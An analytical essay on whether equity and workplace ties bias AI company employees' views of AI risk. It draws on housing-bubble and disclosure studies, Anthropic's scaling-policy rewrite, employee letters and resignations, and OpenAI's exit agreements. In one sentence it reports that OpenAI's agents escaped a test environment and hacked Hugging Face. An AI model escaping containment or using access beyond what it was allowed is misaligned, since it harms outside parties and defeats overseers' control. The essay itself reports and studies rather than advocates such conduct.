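The economists selected 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in early 2006, and used public records to trace the homes each had owned. For comparison, they did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practice real estate law. The analysts are the better comparison because they worked at similar firms and also earned more during the boom. The lawyers resembled the managers in age and location.

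If the managers had seen the crash coming, they should have sold more homes than the others between 2004 and 2006, or at least bought fewer.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| The same, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
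| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| The same, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| The same, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

The managers bought more than both other groups in all three years, and they sold less than the analysts. Most of the yearly differences could be due to chance, but in 2005 the managers clearly bought more than the analysts, even after adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes. The gap was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was much bigger than in New York, although that comparison included only 52 people.

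The managers' decisions also cost them money. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's results from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping their original homes and never trading. All three groups would have done better if they hadn't traded, but trading cost the managers 2.7 percentage points more than it cost the analysts. The gap between the managers and the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance.

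The economists found few signs that the managers knew about the danger but had arranged for somebody else to bear it. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the purchase price, like everyone else, and did not favor states where lenders have little power to pursue a borrower who defaults. The evidence also seems to count against the explanation that they simply had large bonuses and wanted nicer houses. Someone who expected the bonuses to stop should have bought cautiously for her income, and the managers did not, as far as the rather noisy income data can show. They also sold many of these homes in 2007 and 2008, apparently because they had lost their jobs, so they did not enjoy them for long.

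Some of the managers worked on the sell side, creating and selling the securities, and others on the buy side, investing in them. Trading homes cost the sellers six percentage points more than it cost the buyers. If the sellers had known they were passing on bad products, they should have been more careful with their own homes than the buyers were. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis also did nearly seven points worse than those at the firms that held up best.

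Motivated reasoning would explain this well, because the sellers had an obvious reason to believe in rising house prices. But people who were already optimistic about housing may have been more likely to take those jobs, or colleagues may have persuaded one another. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the possible reasons for the managers' mistake, and that a perfectly rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble.

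There is some evidence against that last excuse. In a preliminary draft of the study, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) found that real estate lawyers, who also knew the property market well but did not work in securitization, did better with their own homes than the securitization managers did. But the lawyers may just have been better at buying houses, since they handled property deals for a living.

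The study has other limits. It covers mid-level managers, whose bosses may have known more. It reports averages, so a minority could have seen the crash coming. The economists could not see the managers' other investments, and some managers may have bet against housing elsewhere, though this was difficult and expensive. The study measured beliefs about house prices in general. A manager could have known that a particular bundle of loans was terrible and still expected house prices to keep rising, which would explain the emails.

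Even so, this is strong evidence that the average manager was not lying about the housing market. It is much weaker evidence of motivated reasoning, since several kinds of honest error would lead to the same purchases. Critics who think AI company employees privately expect disaster should take the comparison seriously, because people can sell something very dangerous while sincerely believing it is fine, and can bet their own savings on it.

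### What happens when people disclose a conflict

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it, so that listeners can discount the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, found that disclosure can leave listeners worse off. They asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who knew more about it. Some of the advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to compensate, so they earned less than estimators who were not told about the conflict.

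Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, proposed two reasons why advisers behave this way. Some exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount what they say, and others feel the warning has given them permission, an effect called moral licensing. In a review of this research, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, report stronger evidence for moral licensing. Participants judged deliberately misleading advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. The evidence on exaggeration was more mixed, since some advisers became more restrained, thinking an obvious exaggeration would backfire.

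Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. In another experiment by the same three researchers, people chose between two dice games with different prizes, and one game was clearly worse. Some advisers would win a prize only if the person they advised chose the worse game. When such an adviser recommended that game without disclosing the conflict, 52% of people followed the advice. When the adviser disclosed the conflict, 81% did, even though they trusted the advice less. They felt awkward about refusing because it would have looked like an accusation or a failure to help.

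Later experiments suggest that the effects of disclosure depend heavily on the setting. People were less likely to follow bad advice if they could choose in private or had time to think. Other researchers found that disclosure works better when listeners can punish bad advisers, or when they get repeated feedback and advisers have reputations to protect. Loewenstein and colleagues doubt that many real situations offer enough of either. Deck and Tracy gave advisers a reputation to protect in a more recent coin-jar experiment, *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They still warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

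An AI company employee who mentions her shares in a blog post is disclosing them in one of the better settings, because her readers are alone, can take their time and can look up what a critic thinks. A legislator's aide who asks her about a bill in person is in a situation closer to the dice game. In either case, people learn from her disclosure that she has a conflict of interest, but not how much it has affected her judgment. Loewenstein and colleagues still think people are entitled to know about the conflict, but would rather remove it where possible.

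### How far the findings apply to AI companies

The agents in the valuation experiments could gain a few dollars, while a long-serving Anthropic employee may own shares worth millions. Nobody knows how the bias grows with the stakes, so it may not be far larger for the employee. Agents on a fixed fee were also biased, so some of the effect probably comes from working for somebody, and giving away shares would not change that part.

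High personal stakes can also motivate people to get the answer right, and an employee who fears that AI could kill her has a strong reason to want an accurate view of the danger. But the securitization managers had good reason to judge the housing market accurately too, and they still misjudged it.

AI company employees also get slower feedback on the largest questions. The housing market proved the managers wrong within a few years, but the belief that a company should stay at the frontier may never be tested that way. Employees' judgment is probably more reliable on technical details, where mistakes are discovered sooner, although a company can still choose which tests to fund and publish, as the drug trials show.

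Many of these employees cared about AI safety before they had any shares, which is a real difference from the experiments. The students who read the testimony before learning their side were much less biased, and someone who studied the arguments about AI risk as an outsider may have a similar advantage. But that advantage covers only what she read before she joined. She will already be an employee when she encounters new evidence about her company's latest model or a new bill in Congress.

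It is harder to say whether a commitment to safety protects people's judgment once they work at an AI company. Auditors have a legal duty to be impartial, and the experiment still found a bias. But none of these studies recruited people who had joined an industry to restrain it. Such people might watch their employer more closely than an auditor watches a client. They might also feel that their good intentions excuse a lot of questionable conduct, as the work on moral licensing suggests, though those experiments lasted only minutes and may not show how people behave over a career.

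Equity differs from a fee or an annual bonus because its value depends on how the company does over many years. This gives employees a reason to worry about accidents that would ruin the company, but not about harm to outsiders that doesn't affect the share price. Cheng and colleagues doubted that paying bankers in restricted stock would be enough to prevent another crisis. A manager who sincerely believes that house prices will keep rising will take the same risks whether she is paid in stock or cash.

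Equity also makes it harder to repeat the home-purchase test on AI company employees. Cheng and colleagues measured belief through home purchases rather than employer stock because loyalty affects whether people hold their own company's shares. An Anthropic employee may have kept all her shares because she is confident about the company's future, because she is loyal to it, or because the lock-up still prevents her from selling.

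## What is the case that AI company employees reason toward their employers' interests?

The evidence on bias comes from auditors, drug researchers and bankers, so critics need an argument to extend it to AI company employees. It has four premises:

1. Employees gain if their company grows.
2. The big questions about AI risk leave a lot of room for judgment.
3. People with a stake in such a question drift toward the answer that suits them.
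4. Employees' views on these questions do suit their companies.

If all four claims are true, employees' interests have probably shaped some of their beliefs. The first three only make bias likely, so the argument also needs the fourth, which has to show that bias has occurred and is the hardest to establish.

### Do employees gain when the company grows?

An early Anthropic employee with $10 million of vested shares would lose $1 million if the share price fell 10%. If she pledged half her shares to charity on the company's most generous terms, it would add three shares for each one she gave. She would keep $5 million, and charity would be due $20 million. The same 10% fall would then cost her $0.5 million and charity $2 million.

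The pledge halves her selfish motive for wanting a higher share price but adds an altruistic one. If she values a dollar for charity at more than 25 cents for herself, her overall motive is stronger than before. Someone who gives away half her wealth probably values it that highly. She may also be less wary of the altruistic motive, since Cusimano and Lombrozo found that people tend to approve of their own biases when they have moral reasons for them.

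Employees may reason toward their employer's interests even when they gain no money by doing so. People don't seem to need a payoff to be biased. In Moore and colleagues' negotiation experiments, agents skewed even their private valuations, although accuracy would have earned them more. Hardly any employee can move the share price. An engineer who decides that AI is too dangerous to build does not make Anthropic less valuable, so she gains no money by believing the opposite. A few employees, however, such as executives and the people who write risk assessments, can affect what the company is worth.

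### How much room is there for judgment?

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) gives an example from inside Anthropic. In May 2025 the company turned on stricter safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that its models posed little risk of helping people build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone" and expects Anthropic to be in it for a long time. Two honest people in that position could look at the same results and disagree about whether a model was safe.

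It is even harder to judge whether a safety-minded company should stay at the frontier, because nobody can know what its rivals would have done without it.

Some questions have clearer answers, though. A critic who commented on Karnofsky's post says Anthropic employees used to tell him the company would secure its models against state-backed hackers before the models became capable enough to require it. He had only an amateur background in computer security, but he thought this was plainly unachievable. He says nearly everyone dismissed him, and many told him to defer to a more experienced colleague of theirs. Karnofsky now sees no plausible way to reach that level of security in the time available without pausing development or doing something nearly as drastic.

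If the critic remembers accurately, many employees were wrong about a fairly answerable question, and their mistake made the company's plan look safer than it was. That would be worse than bias on a question nobody can answer. But this is one person's account, and trust in an expert colleague explains the mistake just as well as motivated reasoning does. The belief was also inconvenient for Anthropic in one way, because it encouraged the company to promise something it could not deliver.

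### Does owning equity change what people think?

Karnofsky says he felt some of this pressure himself. Anthropic's old policy would have forced the company to pause or slow down if it found that a model had crossed the next danger threshold. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models had not crossed it. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

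Employees have also argued in public about whether their own shares affect them. In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written about AI risk for years, announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He put the chance that AI would destroy humanity's future in double digits and said that Anthropic itself could be responsible. He also acknowledged that equity might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company's sales.

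A reader asked why he would take the equity at all. If his job included judging Claude, the reader argued, he should first make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training or release was unsafe.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, and that in a decision as big as whether to drop out of the AI race, choosing safety could cost an employee a lot of money. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He could give some away, and he also wanted security, freedom in choosing later jobs, and money for his family and perhaps children. He said openly that he was weighing selfish reasons as well as altruistic ones. He planned to accept the shares for now and give them up later if his role or his assessment changed. But he will have more to lose when he reconsiders, and the shares could bias that decision too.

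A second Anthropic employee replied that equity barely affected their own decisions. They said that pledging half of it to charity had been easy, and that they had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money and could not remember ever thinking about their shares while doing so. If money drove them, they said, they would have put much more effort into reducing their taxes. They added that their colleagues held far more equity and wanted to fund similar causes, so even with no shares, the employee would have had about 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed.

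This employee said they could be biased by their social circle, their stable and prestigious job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know. They thought just living in Berkeley or San Francisco could easily affect a person's views ten times as much as equity does.

Another reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, and the experiments support this. In Moore and colleagues' study, the buyers' agents greatly underestimated their own bias. An employee who never notices thinking about her shares would probably report the same thing whether they had no effect on her or biased her badly. The reasons based on behavior, such as the easy pledge and the neglected taxes, are better evidence, and they suggest that this person isn't greedy. But they don't show that the person can judge Anthropic impartially, because someone who plans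 to give the money away still wants the company to do well.

The employee is probably right that social ties and status matter a great deal, since even the agents on a fixed fee were biased. But the claim that equity adds only a tiny amount of bias rests on the employee's impression, and people can't reliably compare the sizes of biases they can't feel. If the employee is also right about colleagues' equity, one person's shares matter less than critics think, but nearly everyone at Anthropic who hopes to see those causes funded has a reason to want the company to grow.

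### Do employees' beliefs suit their companies?

The belief that a careful company should stay at the frontier suits a company at the frontier. In 2023 Anthropic defended this belief by arguing that researchers need access to very capable models, because some of the most serious dangers might appear only in those models and some safety methods work only on large ones. Carlsmith adds that leading companies are unusually well placed to set good standards for testing, share credible evidence of danger and support regulation. He thinks Anthropic is more likely than others to do these things and that this outweighs its contribution to the race, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

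Critics reply that a company at the frontier speeds up everyone else. They also think Anthropic has changed its position. One commenter on Karnofsky's post says chief executive Dario Amodei told early investors the company would not advance the frontier, and another says he also understood that the company had made this promise, although many employees disputed it. Anthropic has since released models it describes as the most capable available. If its leaders changed their minds, they did so as staying at the frontier was becoming extremely profitable. Motivated reasoning would produce that pattern, but so would an honest response to rivals moving faster than expected.

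Employees' belief that Anthropic should stay at the frontier is weak evidence of bias, because few people would take a job there without it. Suppose 95% of employees who reason toward the company's interests hold this belief, as do 85% of other employees. The likelihood ratio is then only about 1.1, so learning that a particular employee holds the belief should hardly change anyone's opinion of how she reasons.

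Some employees also hold beliefs that don't suit their company. Carlsmith thinks no private company should be in a position to impose this much risk on everyone alive, and that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave AI safety to the companies. People who believed whatever was in their financial interest would be unlikely to say such things.

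This counts in their favor, but less than it seems to. Carlsmith and Karnofsky can believe that AI is very dangerous and keep working at Anthropic, as long as they also believe that the world is better off with Anthropic competing to build it. Their interests bear mainly on that second belief, so critics should look for bias there.

### Karnofsky's case for the new safety policy

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The first version, released in September 2023, listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. Many people took it as a promise that Anthropic would stop if the safeguards weren't ready. The third version, released in February 2026, removed that implied promise. Karnofsky led the rewrite and published his own reasons for it.

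In 2023 he had helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, develop the idea behind such policies. He wanted to build agreement about the dangers, try out practices that governments could later require, and push companies to prepare safeguards urgently. He says getting one company to pause on its own was never a main goal. METR's original proposal suggested that a company could sometimes keep going if its rivals did.

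Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when its targets were ambitious but achievable. For example, it got departments across Anthropic to cooperate on stopping users from tricking Claude into helping with chemical and biological weapons. But people generally understood the targets for more capable models to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could meet the requirement only by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar.

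He argues that pausing alone would probably backfire. Some rivals would see it as an opportunity. With the evidence still inconclusive, Anthropic would look alarmist, and other developers would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company that is winning the race is more believable when it proposes that everyone stop. He accepts that a solo pause could be right in some future situation, but he doesn't trust himself to define it in advance. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a summary by the research group GovAI, describes a similar argument from the company itself, that if Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

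Karnofsky also thinks the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model was dangerous could have shut down much of the business. The new policy requires regular Risk Reports that describe the danger without triggering an automatic penalty. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk system, it must explain how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

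Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible per unit of "business pain". He says this is not because he values profit for its own sake, but because when a safety measure is very burdensome and achieves little, employees follow its letter and ignore its spirit, safety staff waste time on it, and people turn against safety rules in general. He has also found that policymakers care enormously about whether a measure is practical without slowing the industry. He argues that if companies do more and more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down", regulation can gradually make those things compulsory. He still hopes for stricter rules, and the new policy includes recommendations for the whole industry that go well beyond what Anthropic promises to do alone.

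### How critics read it

Transformer reports that critics see the argument for measures that don't slow companies down as motivated reasoning. Their suspicion is understandable, since an Anthropic employee has concluded that the best safety measures are the ones that burden Anthropic least. One commenter on Karnofsky's post was astonished that so few people had mentioned the money, given that Karnofsky's wife was about to become a billionaire. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says that Anthropic has abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if it would be dangerous, but notes that Karnofsky did not work there when it made them.

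Another commenter focused on the admission about pressure. If Anthropic's staff felt pushed to understate the danger, the commenter argued, that casts doubt on the company's ability to govern itself, yet the new policy requires even less of it. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives. He said people also feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and nobody concludes from this that their organization is badly run. This reasonably answers the charge of bad management but not the charge of bias, since bias doesn't require orders.

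Karnofsky's views before he joined Anthropic partly support him. He had already endorsed escape clauses and hoped that company policies would lead to regulation. The critic who complained about Anthropic's security promises says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, but he exempts Karnofsky, whom he found clear and consistent. Others in the discussion disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had described these commitments as including delays where necessary. Karnofsky says he has become more skeptical of rigid promises. His earlier writing can't settle whether his employer's interests shaped his reasoning, because he had a stake in Anthropic before he wrote it. He started there full-time in January 2025, but his wife had co-founded the company in 2021.

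It is more telling that Karnofsky accepts the same argument for Anthropic's rivals. He hopes other developers will adopt similar policies, and sees little harm in them admitting that they won't pause alone. Someone who only wanted to help Anthropic would prefer its competitors to stay bound by strict promises. But Karnofsky expects competitors to break such promises when it matters, so this concession does little to hurt Anthropic.

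Much of the disagreement seems to be about the danger itself. Karnofsky thinks many small improvements can make disaster less likely. If he is right, it makes sense to start with the easiest ones. Critics who think only a large slowdown can prevent disaster see easy measures as nearly worthless, and would do so even if someone with no shares in an AI company proposed them. In a separate online debate, one defender of safety work inside AI companies argued that developers hate delays to a release but will tolerate losing 5% of their computing power, so safety teams can get a lot done if they avoid causing delays. Someone replied that safety work that never delays anything is a public relations shield. Neither could show how much the 5% would improve safety.

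Outsiders could test some of Karnofsky's argument. If he is right that the old policy discouraged honesty, independent reviewers should find the new Risk Reports franker than earlier assessments. His claim that a solo pause would backfire is much harder to test, and the case against pausing depends heavily on it. His family also has a large financial stake in it, so readers should want more support than his judgment alone.

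### Hiring, colleagues and rivals

A company's staff can come to share a convenient view without any of them reasoning badly. Suppose half of 1,000 qualified engineers think a careful company should stay at the frontier. If 10% of the believers but only 1% of the doubters end up working at such a company, it will have 50 believers and 5 doubters, so 91% of its staff will hold the view. If 10% of the believers and 40% of the doubters then leave in the first year, the figure rises to 94% without anyone changing their mind.

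Something like this appears to happen at OpenAI. One employee wrote in an online discussion that many people who worry about human extinction refuse to work there, and that those who do join often become stressed and leave. The employee said most of those who left did so because they felt unhappy or sidelined, not because the company fired them for their beliefs. Another participant thought this amounted to filtering them out. Either way, the people who remain are less worried on average.

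The OpenAI employee also doubted that most staff have strong views about where AI is heading. The employee compared them to Amazon staff, few of whom presumably have firm opinions on the future of delivery drones. Many people care more about the pay, the work and their families. This is a problem for the whole argument, since someone who has never thought about whether their company should exist hasn't reasoned their way to a convenient answer, though they may still repeat one they picked up at work.

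Colleagues also affect people who do think about it. Carlsmith worried that Anthropic might be an echo chamber. One commenter on Karnofsky's post guesses that nearly half of all AI safety talent works at Anthropic. If that rough guess is close, an employee who wants a second opinion from another expert will often ask a coworker.

Another participant in the OpenAI discussion found it worrying that people at so many AI companies think their own company would use power better than whichever one would replace it. If the staff of four companies each think theirs is the most careful, at least three of the four groups are wrong. The more modest belief, that one's company is better than its likely replacement, could be true of all four, because each might otherwise lose its place to somebody reckless. The pattern is still good evidence that many people in the industry overrate their employers, but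 it doesn't identify which ones, and hiring could explain it as well as wishful thinking could.

### What could an employee do about it?

The financial remedies are the easiest to compare. The table shows what a 10% fall in the share price would cost an employee who starts with $10 million of equity.

| Arrangement | Loss to the employee | Loss to charity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the shares | $1 million | None |
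| Pledge a quarter, with a one-for-one match | $0.75 million | $0.5 million |
| Pledge half, with a three-for-one match | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| The same, but charity sells its shares before the fall | $0.5 million | None |
| Take $10 million in cash, or refuse the equity | None | None |

A binding pledge stops the employee from backing out of giving, but charity can still lose money if the company does badly. She can remove most of that risk by having the charitable fund sell its shares as soon as the rules allow. But if she expects the price to keep rising, selling early will look to her like taking money from the causes she cares about.

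Cash pay would remove the direct link between employees' pay and the share price. Carlsmith considered several versions, including paying only safety staff in cash, with total pay equal to everyone else's. That seems better than paying them less, which would push people who care about both safety and money into building more capable models. But he noted that a salary can also bias people, since someone who depends on it may not want to annoy the boss.

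Refusing equity is the clearest and most expensive signal an employee can send to outsiders. An early employee who turned down $10 million would also give up the chance to send $20 million to charity. By the second employee's reasoning, she would still want her colleagues' shares to do well because of the causes they fund. One participant in the exchange thought refusal mattered more for Carlsmith than for most employees, because the public may one day need to trust his judgment. Another pointed out that holding shares can be useful inside the company, because a warning is more persuasive from someone who also stands to lose money.

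None of these remedies addresses the influence of friends, status or loyalty. One participant argued that people who join AI companies should refuse equity and make an explicit plan for handling the influence of the people they spend the most time with. He or she thought AI pessimists need such a plan too. Carlsmith intends to stay in touch with people with a variety of views. He wouldn't promise that his opinions will never move closer to his colleagues', since he might learn something from them. But he published his views in detail before he started, so if they change, readers can see how much and ask him why.

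## What do employees' own choices and forecasts show?

People can't reliably report their own biases, so what AI company employees do is often better evidence than what they say. Choices that involve a sacrifice are the most useful evidence, because an employee whose reasoning was biased toward her employer's interests would be less likely to make them. An employee who leaves before any shares vest can give up a lot of money, whereas one who signs a letter that the chief executive has also signed gives up very little.

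### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that progress. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

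*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a launch-day copy of the public list of signatories, has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Many of the signatories presumably own shares in companies that profit from rapid progress, yet they asked for a way to slow it down.

But signing required little sacrifice. Dario Amodei and four of his co-founders signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the letter, the signatories also don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of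 them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

The signatories argued that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. An employee who wants to believe that her company should stay at the frontier can agree with this and keep working while governments develop the tools. An unbiased employee who thinks a solo pause would backfire can sign for the same reason, so a signature is weak evidence of whether an employee's reasoning is motivated.

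Signing the letter also reveals little about how dangerous a signatory thinks AI is. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI could easily wipe out humanity, complained that the letter "softpedals" the danger. The phrase "emerging risks", for example, could mean models that hack other companies or machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but thinks this was worth it because people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Jeremy Hadfield, an Anthropic signatory, wrote that he didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes other disagreements, including a Google researcher's fear that deliberately slowing AI could do more harm than good.

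Some of the 70 public comments are more telling than the signatures. Swante Scholz of Google worried that his company was contributing to a race that makes catastrophe much more likely. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic asked for immediate binding regulation, saying the risks were too serious to leave to voluntary commitments. All three went further than the letter under their own names. But only about 6% of signatories left a comment, and many comments were much milder.

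Nearly a quarter of the signatories (267) withheld their names, including staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Some may have feared their employers' reaction, which would be a sign of self-censorship. But people who signed before the launch may not have known that their company would support the letter, and others may have wanted to avoid online abuse from strangers.

Anthropic's employees were the most likely to sign, according to an estimate by Andrew Trask that thezvi relays. Trask compared the signatures on launch day with each company's staff count on LinkedIn.

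| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic's staff signed at a higher rate than Google's, even though their wealth depends much more on AI models, so shareholdings alone did not determine who signed. But Anthropic also attracts people who worry about AI, and its chief executive had signed. The Google figure is particularly rough because the signatories include people from other parts of the business, such as its cloud division. The 90% of Anthropic's staff who did not sign did not necessarily disagree with the letter, as many may not have seen it by that evening.

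### Letters that asked more of employers

Employees have also signed letters that their companies had more reason to dislike. In one, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist pressure from the US military to loosen restrictions on how it could use their AI. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

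These employees were siding with a competitor and asking their own companies to risk losing a powerful customer, which financial self-interest does not explain well. But the letter was only about how that customer would use AI. An employee could judge this military question impartially and still be biased about whether her company should keep building AI, which affects her career and shares far more.

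In 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI developers signed a letter asking Governor Gavin Newsom to sign California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. He vetoed it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so current employees of those companies who signed the letter were publicly contradicting their employers. Anthropic's staff risked less because the company had said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and former employees risked less because they had already left.

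This is fairly good evidence that the current OpenAI, Google and Meta employees who signed had not simply adopted their company's view, but we can infer very little from it about the thousands of colleagues who didn't sign. Some of them may have opposed the bill for good reasons or quietly supported it, and most had probably never read it.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from large amounts of data. *Meet Jacob Coxon* (Free Press Journal) reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He also signed "Pacing the Frontier". He resigned on 8 September 2026, writing in a post that "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said he was leaving the industry.

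Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months and that employees must stay for six before any of their equity vests. If his shares would have vested in stages, two more months would have earned him only the first installment, but by leaving he gave up the rest too. He had joined around the time of the May 2026 funding round, and by the flotation Anthropic's share price was about 40% above that round's price. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which probably made the sacrifice easier to afford but also means he could lose money if his criticism of OpenAI leads to stricter rules.

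Coxon's choice shows that at least one employee concluded that the company was acting irresponsibly despite the prospect of Anthropic shares. It doesn't show how many of his colleagues would have reached the same conclusion if they had no shares. He was also new to the company, so he had had less time than most to form the friendships and loyalties that can bias people as much as money can.

In his resignation thread, which Yeniçağ published in Turkish as *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken the risks to heart. He thought people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to build the technology themselves. He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully in the press to seem reasonable, but admit their fears in private.

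If he is right, Anthropic's staff are not lying when they talk about the danger, and some people at AI companies censor themselves by making it sound less serious than they think it is. That doesn't fit the theory, which Coxon explicitly rejected, that companies talk about catastrophe as marketing.

Coxon came closest to describing motivated reasoning when he told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead. An employee who exaggerates how reckless her company's rivals are will find it easier to believe that her own company should stay in the race. But Coxon already disagreed with his colleagues about racing, which may be why their fears seemed excessive to him. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he worried that it would later.

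### The colleague who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly the next day that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one.

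Anthropic was about ten weeks from going public, and an admission like this could have put off investors. An employee trying to protect the share price would hardly have volunteered it. But Hubinger did not conclude that he should leave or that Anthropic should stop. Like Karnofsky and Carlsmith, he could believe AI was extremely dangerous without having to believe that his own work made things worse.

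Stanciuc describes Hubinger and Coxon as agreeing about the danger but disagreeing about whether competition is a good enough reason to continue. Financial bias would produce this pattern, since Coxon, who left, had no vested Anthropic shares, while Hubinger, who stayed, is a senior employee who probably has plenty. But their jobs also differed. Hubinger had been working on safety, so he had more reason to think his own work made AI less dangerous. Coxon had spent three years making models more capable and had switched to safety research only a week before he resigned. Two people are far too few to separate these explanations.

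### What OpenAI's exit agreements did to the evidence

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI and left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do anything a person can. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize it. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose his vested equity, which he estimated at about 85% of his family's net worth.

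Departing OpenAI staff had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested shares, according to a document that Hasnain quotes from Vox. The exit agreement barred them from ever criticizing the company and from acknowledging that the agreement existed, according to a Vox passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. A California employment lawyer called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

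Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed by the provision and had not known about it. Vox then published company documents from 2023 with his signature. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it only about a month earlier. OpenAI later promised not to cancel vested equity and to release former employees from the agreements.

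Kokotajlo may therefore have lost less than he expected. But he didn't know that when he refused, so his decision is still strong evidence that he was willing to give up a lot of money for the right to speak. It is weaker evidence about how money affects the beliefs of current employees, because he had already decided to leave.

The agreements also make it hard to interpret the silence of everyone else who left before May 2024. Suppose 100 people leave a company and 40 of them think it is behaving dangerously. If everyone is free to talk and half of these critics do, 80 people stay silent, of whom 20 are critics. An outsider who hears nothing from a particular person should then lower their estimate of the chance that the person is a critic from 40% to 25%. If the company threatens their shares and only two critics speak, 98 people stay silent, of whom 38 are critics. The estimate then falls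 only to 39%, so the outsider learns almost nothing from the person's silence.

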